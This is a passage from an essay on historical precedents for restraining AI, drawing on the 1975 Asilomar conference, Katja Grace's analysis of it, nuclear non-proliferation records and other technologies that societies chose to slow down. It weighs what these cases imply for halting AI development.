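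The objection is strongest against a treaty that relies on promises. Inspectors with access to both countries' data centres would not have to trust either government, and they could watch American companies as closely as Chinese ones. But such inspections would be burdensome. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) judged that governments would accept less of this burden for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a fairly low priority, though it said the difference might shrink as the danger became more pressing.

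The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argue that traditional arms control does not suit AGI, and raise an "AI cartel" as one alternative. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay on the Baruch Plan, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. That would favour limits on the largest training runs over MIRI's wider controls on research.

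An article in War on the Rocks makes the more basic point that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. A freeze on AI would avoid part of the 1946 dispute, since the United States and China could stop on the same day and neither would have to disarm first. But the United States would be some months ahead, so China would have to accept second place in return for knowing that the Americans could not pull further ahead. Stalin refused a comparable bargain when he expected to have his own bomb within a few years.

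## Did the early writers read the history correctly?

The AI-risk writers mentioned nuclear history in passing and barely examined Asilomar. MIRI published Grace's study of the conference in 2015, after MIRI researchers had argued for years that a halt to AI was unrealistic. Grace wanted to check the familiar story that scientists had spotted a danger early and prevented it. When MIRI announced the study, it noted that nobody had independently checked the conclusions.

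### Six handicaps

Grace asked how closely Asilomar resembled current efforts to prepare for AI, how successful it had been, and what else people might learn from it. She used published histories, participants' recollections, and interviews with Berg, Baltimore and George Church, a Harvard geneticist who had worked in the field since about the time of the conference. She also interviewed Alexander Berger, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, about what made AI safety work look unpromising to him. She drew six features from his answers and checked whether Asilomar had them too, because an earlier effort that had succeeded despite the same handicaps would make AI safety work look less hopeless.

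| Handicap | Asilomar | AI safety work in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is new | Partly; the organisms were new, but gloves and quarantine were not | Yes, more so; the feared outcomes include rule by non-humans |
| Few leading scientists are worried | No; several led the effort, though others objected | Largely yes |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes; it drew on virology, bacteriology and epidemiology | Yes |
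| The remedy is useless if the danger is not real | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Mixed; some of the basic research has other uses |
| There is little chance to learn from mistakes | Yes; nobody can recall an escaped microbe | Yes |
| People must act 15 years or more in advance | No; biologists had already planned the experiments | Yes |

Asilomar differed most from AI safety work in its timing. Grace found no sign that anyone there had tried to prevent a distant danger. No one had prepared for the easy splicing technique, which surprised even Baltimore. Biologists paused their work 13 months after learning about it, helped by earlier debates about the ethics of genetics but not by any research on this particular hazard.

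On this evidence, the AI-risk writers had good reason in 2008 not to expect an Asilomar for AI. But Asilomar is a closer parallel to AI in 2026 than it was when Grace wrote, because the two clearest differences in her comparison, the lack of worried experts and how far off the danger was, have both shrunk.

### Success against a danger that was hardly there

The biologists achieved most of their immediate aims. As far as anyone knows, they all kept the moratorium. They also agreed on rules, and NIH adopted a version of them. But the danger they feared turned out to be almost non-existent, so the rules probably prevented no disaster.

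Experts still disagree about whether the biologists should have known this. Berg told Grace that many of his colleagues now think they should have, because microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time. Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, had already made much the same argument in September 1974. He wrote to Berg that new combinations of DNA must already arise in the human gut, and that any with an advantage would have spread long ago. Davis was right, but he was reasoning from general principles with little data. Grace tentatively accepted the majority view at the time that the concern was worth acting on.

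It is harder to know whether the rules would have worked against a real danger. Grace thought they would have helped somewhat, but showed how little that might mean with an example in which a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and precautions halve the chance. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions make the problem half as bad, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. The AI-risk writers worried about dangers of the second kind, for which Asilomar's graded precautions are a poor model unless they make an accident very unlikely.

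One of the main precautions was also weaker than people believed. Biologists had removed genes for making essential nutrients from their laboratory strains, so that an escaped microbe would starve. Church and his colleagues later repeated some of the tests and found that the strains could survive on nutrients released by wild *E. coli* that had burst. Nobody was harmed, because the organisms were not dangerous.

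The AI-risk writers would have cared most about whether the scientists could have stopped a field that looked truly dangerous, but Grace could not settle this. The biologists did forbid a few experiments, and they could have moved others into stricter categories. But the top category was already the strictest they knew how to design, and stopping the whole field would have been a far greater sacrifice than a seven-month pause. A significant minority also believed that nobody should ever restrict science. Watson said in 1979 that he would not spend a penny looking for diseases caused by recombinant DNA. Grace doubted that a shared but unproven sense of moderate danger would have overcome such attitudes.

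Asilomar therefore cannot show whether scientists would give up a whole field, because the biologists never had to decide.

### What the organisers kept off the agenda

Krimsky, the historian on whom Grace relied most, thought the conference was a severely limited way to make policy. The participants assessed experiments they themselves wanted to do. They left out weapons and the genetic engineering of people, and did not consider what companies might do with the technique. GMWatch (2025) quotes another historian, Charles Weiner, as saying that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends".

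Baltimore announced the exclusions at the opening session. He and Berg later explained that scientists had no special competence in ethics and no control over germ warfare, and both thought the meeting succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. Later conferences on embryonic stem cells could not limit themselves in this way, and Berg recalled that people talked past one another about when life begins.

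The organisers' decision to leave out weapons had a drawback. One of the working groups thought military uses might be the greatest hazard of all and urged governments to ban them by treaty. After the conference, Baltimore asked the US arms control agency whether the Biological Weapons Convention already banned them. According to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the friendly Soviet delegates at Asilomar were involved in their country's secret germ-weapons programme. A discussion of weapons would hardly have exposed them, but participants in an arms race were present at the best-known case of scientific self-restraint.

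The other gap was the deliberate release of engineered organisms. The scientists equated safety with containment, which could not work for crops that farmers would plant in open fields. *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 critique in Issues in Science and Technology prompted by gene editing, describes the long fight over modified food as the public reopening all the questions that Asilomar had excluded. That account may give one conference too much weight, since trade disputes and distrust of seed companies would probably have caused a fight anyway. But the critics are right that rules for laboratories settled very little about the technology's later uses.

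Asilomar's narrow agenda would be difficult to copy at an AI meeting. Berg could separate laboratory accidents from war, commerce and social change because the risk of accidents came first. With AI, people worry about accidents, weapons and lost jobs at the same time, and often about the same models.

### Fear, money and a vote the organisers did not want

The scientists also had selfish reasons to agree. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained who would pay if an experiment hurt somebody, and that the Department of Labor, not their friends at NIH, was responsible for workplace safety. Lawyers would have found the talk elementary, he recalled, but it frightened the scientists. One of them, Robert Sinsheimer, was disturbed that his colleagues seemed to worry more about lawsuits than about giving people cancer.

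Cobb concludes that the scientists accepted rules because they expected federal ones to be harsher. He adds that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg had learned to his horror that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, were seeking a patent on the technique. If this had come out there, the scientists' offer to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

The organisers expected to lose a vote, so they planned to present the statement as their own advice to the National Academy of Sciences without holding one. Participants insisted on voting and approved the statement overwhelmingly. The organisers kept editing it afterwards, and Sinsheimer complained that the published version differed in important ways from the one he had voted on. The plasmid panel asked unsuccessfully for its full report to be published alongside the statement. Krimsky suggests that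 the organisers feared the report would look like a minority report, because Baltimore had warned that if scientists could not agree, others would decide for them.

NIH's new committee had a similar argument that July. Its draft guidelines weakened some of the safety measures, and 48 biologists signed a petition against the draft before the committee settled on a final version.

Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private". This is slightly unfair, since the journalists there could report everything once the meeting ended, but the public could only read about decisions others had made. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that this kind of self-regulation won scientists their autonomy in the short run and led to distrust later.

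The biologists' self-interest makes Asilomar no worse a precedent for AI, and perhaps a better one, because a halt that relied on unusual virtue would be hard to repeat. The biologists were no more selfless than other people. They faced possible lawsuits and legislation, and they could expect to resume work soon if they agreed on rules. Governments can put similar pressure on AI companies. The AI-risk writers asked whether researchers would choose to stop, but paid less attention to what might make stopping the safer choice for them.

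### The view from 2025

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. Cernea Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that Luis Campos, a Rice University historian and one of the organisers, told them people remember the 1975 meeting in three incompatible ways. Some see it as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless interruption of good science, and others as an elite's attempt to escape regulation.

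Grace's evidence gives some support to each view. The scientists restrained themselves, they overestimated the danger, and they wanted to keep Congress from intervening. Writers who cite Asilomar as a success or a failure usually mention only one of these points.

Alex Capron, one of the lawyers at the original meeting, remembered scientists queuing at a payphone to tell their laboratories about the new techniques. In Connecticut Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), he said most of them were more excited than worried. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who has compared Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, said that so few people did such work in 1975 that they could more or less keep it under control. He found it hard to imagine a repeat now that the tools are cheap and widespread.

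The organisers of the anniversary meeting tried to correct the old exclusions by inviting social scientists, activists, Indigenous people and 60 younger researchers, and by putting weapons and environmental release on the agenda. The meeting produced 27 separate statements, each needing support from only about a tenth of those attending. It covered so many subjects that there was no single decision to take. Even so, Cobb noticed that nobody had debated the engineering of human embryos or experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

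The anniversary also drew attention to a newer case that resembles AGI more closely. "Mirror life" would be organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nobody has made any. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had recently joined other researchers in calling for a moratorium. They were trying to stop something dangerous before it existed, which Grace had not found at Asilomar. It is too early to say whether they will succeed. No industry yet depends on mirror life, so they are asking for much less than a halt to AI would require.

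### Did nuclear control fail?

Max More dismissed relinquishment partly because governments failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. One way to test this reasoning is to compare how far the weapons spread with what well-informed people expected. On 21 March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President John F. Kennedy warned that without an agreement to end nuclear tests there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to Real Time 1960s' *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy’s news conference this evening*. He also spoke of a future president facing as many as 25.

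By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel almost certainly had weapons it did not acknowledge. SIPRI (2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states today. Kennedy made his forecast while arguing for a test ban, and the treaty signed in August 1963 still allowed underground tests. Some of the gap between his forecast and the actual number may therefore reflect his pessimism rather than the success of arms control. But more than nine countries could have built a bomb, and several abandoned weapons programs they had started.

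| Country | What it gave up | Reasons that historians commonly give |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six finished bombs, around 1990 | The Cold War was ending, and so was white minority rule |
| Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan | Soviet warheads on their soil, by 1996 | Security assurances, aid, and Russia's hold on the launch codes |
| Sweden | An advanced research programme, in the 1960s | Cost, opposition at home and some expectation of American help |
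| South Korea and Taiwan | Secret programmes in the 1970s and, for Taiwan, the 1980s | Pressure from the United States, which protected both |
| Argentina and Brazil | Rival programmes with possible military uses, by the early 1990s | Civilian rule, better relations and mutual inspections |
| Libya | A programme based on smuggled equipment, in 2003 | Sanctions, diplomacy and the seizure of a shipment |

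Scholars disagree about how much each cause contributed to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to seek the bomb, even after accounting for the fact that countries with no interest in it are more willing to join. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that countries with security guarantees from a nuclear-armed ally were also less likely to seek it. Nicholas Miller emphasises the threat of American sanctions, which worked best on countries that depended on the United States. Jacques Hymans thinks that many programmes failed because governments managed their scientists badly. Cost matters too, but it cannot be the main explanation, because Pakistan and North Korea built bombs while Germany and Japan, which are richer, did not.

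More's claim is therefore wrong as a description of the whole record. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and in a few cases reversed it, but they did much less about countries that already had them. SIPRI estimates that 12,187 warheads existed in January 2026. That is far below the Cold War peak of roughly 70,000, but Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that military stockpiles held about 130 more warheads than a year earlier.

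This distinction matters for AI because the causes of nuclear restraint mostly affected countries that came after the first nuclear powers. The United States could protect South Korea or threaten to abandon it, but no one could do the same to the United States. The nuclear record is encouraging if the danger comes from AI spreading to many countries. But if it comes from whoever builds the first superintelligent machine, the closest parallel is the failure to stop the first five nuclear powers, and it doesn't help that there are nine rather than 25. The AI-risk writers mostly feared the first machine, so their pessimism holds up better against the record than More's does.

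### Two famous cases

Even if the early writers read the history of Asilomar and nuclear weapons correctly, they could infer little about technology in general from two cases. If half of all serious attempts at restraint succeeded, two picked at random would both be failures a quarter of the time.

The writers also chose famous cases. People remember Asilomar because scientists held a dramatic meeting, and nuclear weapons because two of them destroyed cities. Few people notice when a government quietly withdraws a grant, or a company drops a product that regulators would never approve, so the writers' sample leaves out most of the mundane ways in which people restrain technology.

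Researchers have since looked for more cases. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* defines an "Asilomar" as a call by scientists for a moratorium until they can meet to sort out the issues, and counts at least two, with several other contenders. AI Impacts searched for people who acted early against a future risk. One was Leo Szilard, who patented the nuclear chain reaction by 1934 and had persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret by 1936. Both searches, like Loke's collection of cases, began with people who had tried to do something, so neither can show how often a technology stalls without an organised campaign.

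### Grace's list of forgone technologies

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Grace observed that people worried about AI had spent a decade and a half on the enormously ambitious project of designing a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She thought they should hold both projects to the same standard. She had no strong view on whether to slow AI, but believed the idea deserved more thought than it had received.

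Her main historical argument was that people often slow valuable technologies down, or do without them, for reasons of safety or ethics. Her examples include:

- **Vaccines.** American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- **Human reproduction.** Hardly anyone in any country tries to clone people or edit their genes before birth, even without an explicit agreement between governments. A Chinese scientist who edited babies' genes went to prison.
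- **Energy and climate.** Nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering have all advanced much more slowly than they could have.
- **Food and pests.** Opposition has held back modified crops and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population.

Grace added that valuable technologies can stall even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing some 300,000 Americans a year. She concluded that economic forces are weaker than people assume. She thought writers on AI tended to treat any pressure, however small, as irresistible and any delay that wasn't permanent as worthless.

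The list is evidence against the claim that restraint would be unprecedented, but it does not show that restraint is wise. For example, if a strep A vaccine had prevented even a tenth of strep A deaths for 20 years, it would have saved a million people.

One objection is that few of these technologies were as valuable as AI. A country that bans fracking can buy gas, and one that bans human cloning loses almost nothing. AI, however, may eventually do most kinds of work and strengthen every army that uses it. The Singularity Institute had made this point about competitive advantage in 2010. Grace partly anticipated the objection, admitting that nuclear and biological weapons might be on her list only because they are not very useful.

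The reply is strong, but it assumes that the people building AI would get the benefits. Grace pointed out that nobody feels economic pressure to build a machine that spreads caviar on roads. A superintelligence that destroyed its makers would be worth even less to them, so they would have no reason to build one if they expected that outcome. Their incentive to continue comes from doubting the danger or hoping to stop just short of it. Both are stronger for AI than for anything else on her list, because each more capable model has so far been worth more than the last.

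Most of her examples also involve restraint in only some places. Germany closed its nuclear power stations while China built new ones, and farmers in the Americas plant the crops that much of Europe rejects. Such gaps matter little if the aim is to reduce the total amount of something, but they matter a great deal if one exception can be fatal, as Yudkowsky feared. In the Chinese gene-editing case, the norm against editing embryos was strong enough for China to punish the scientist who broke it, but the punishment came only after the babies were born.
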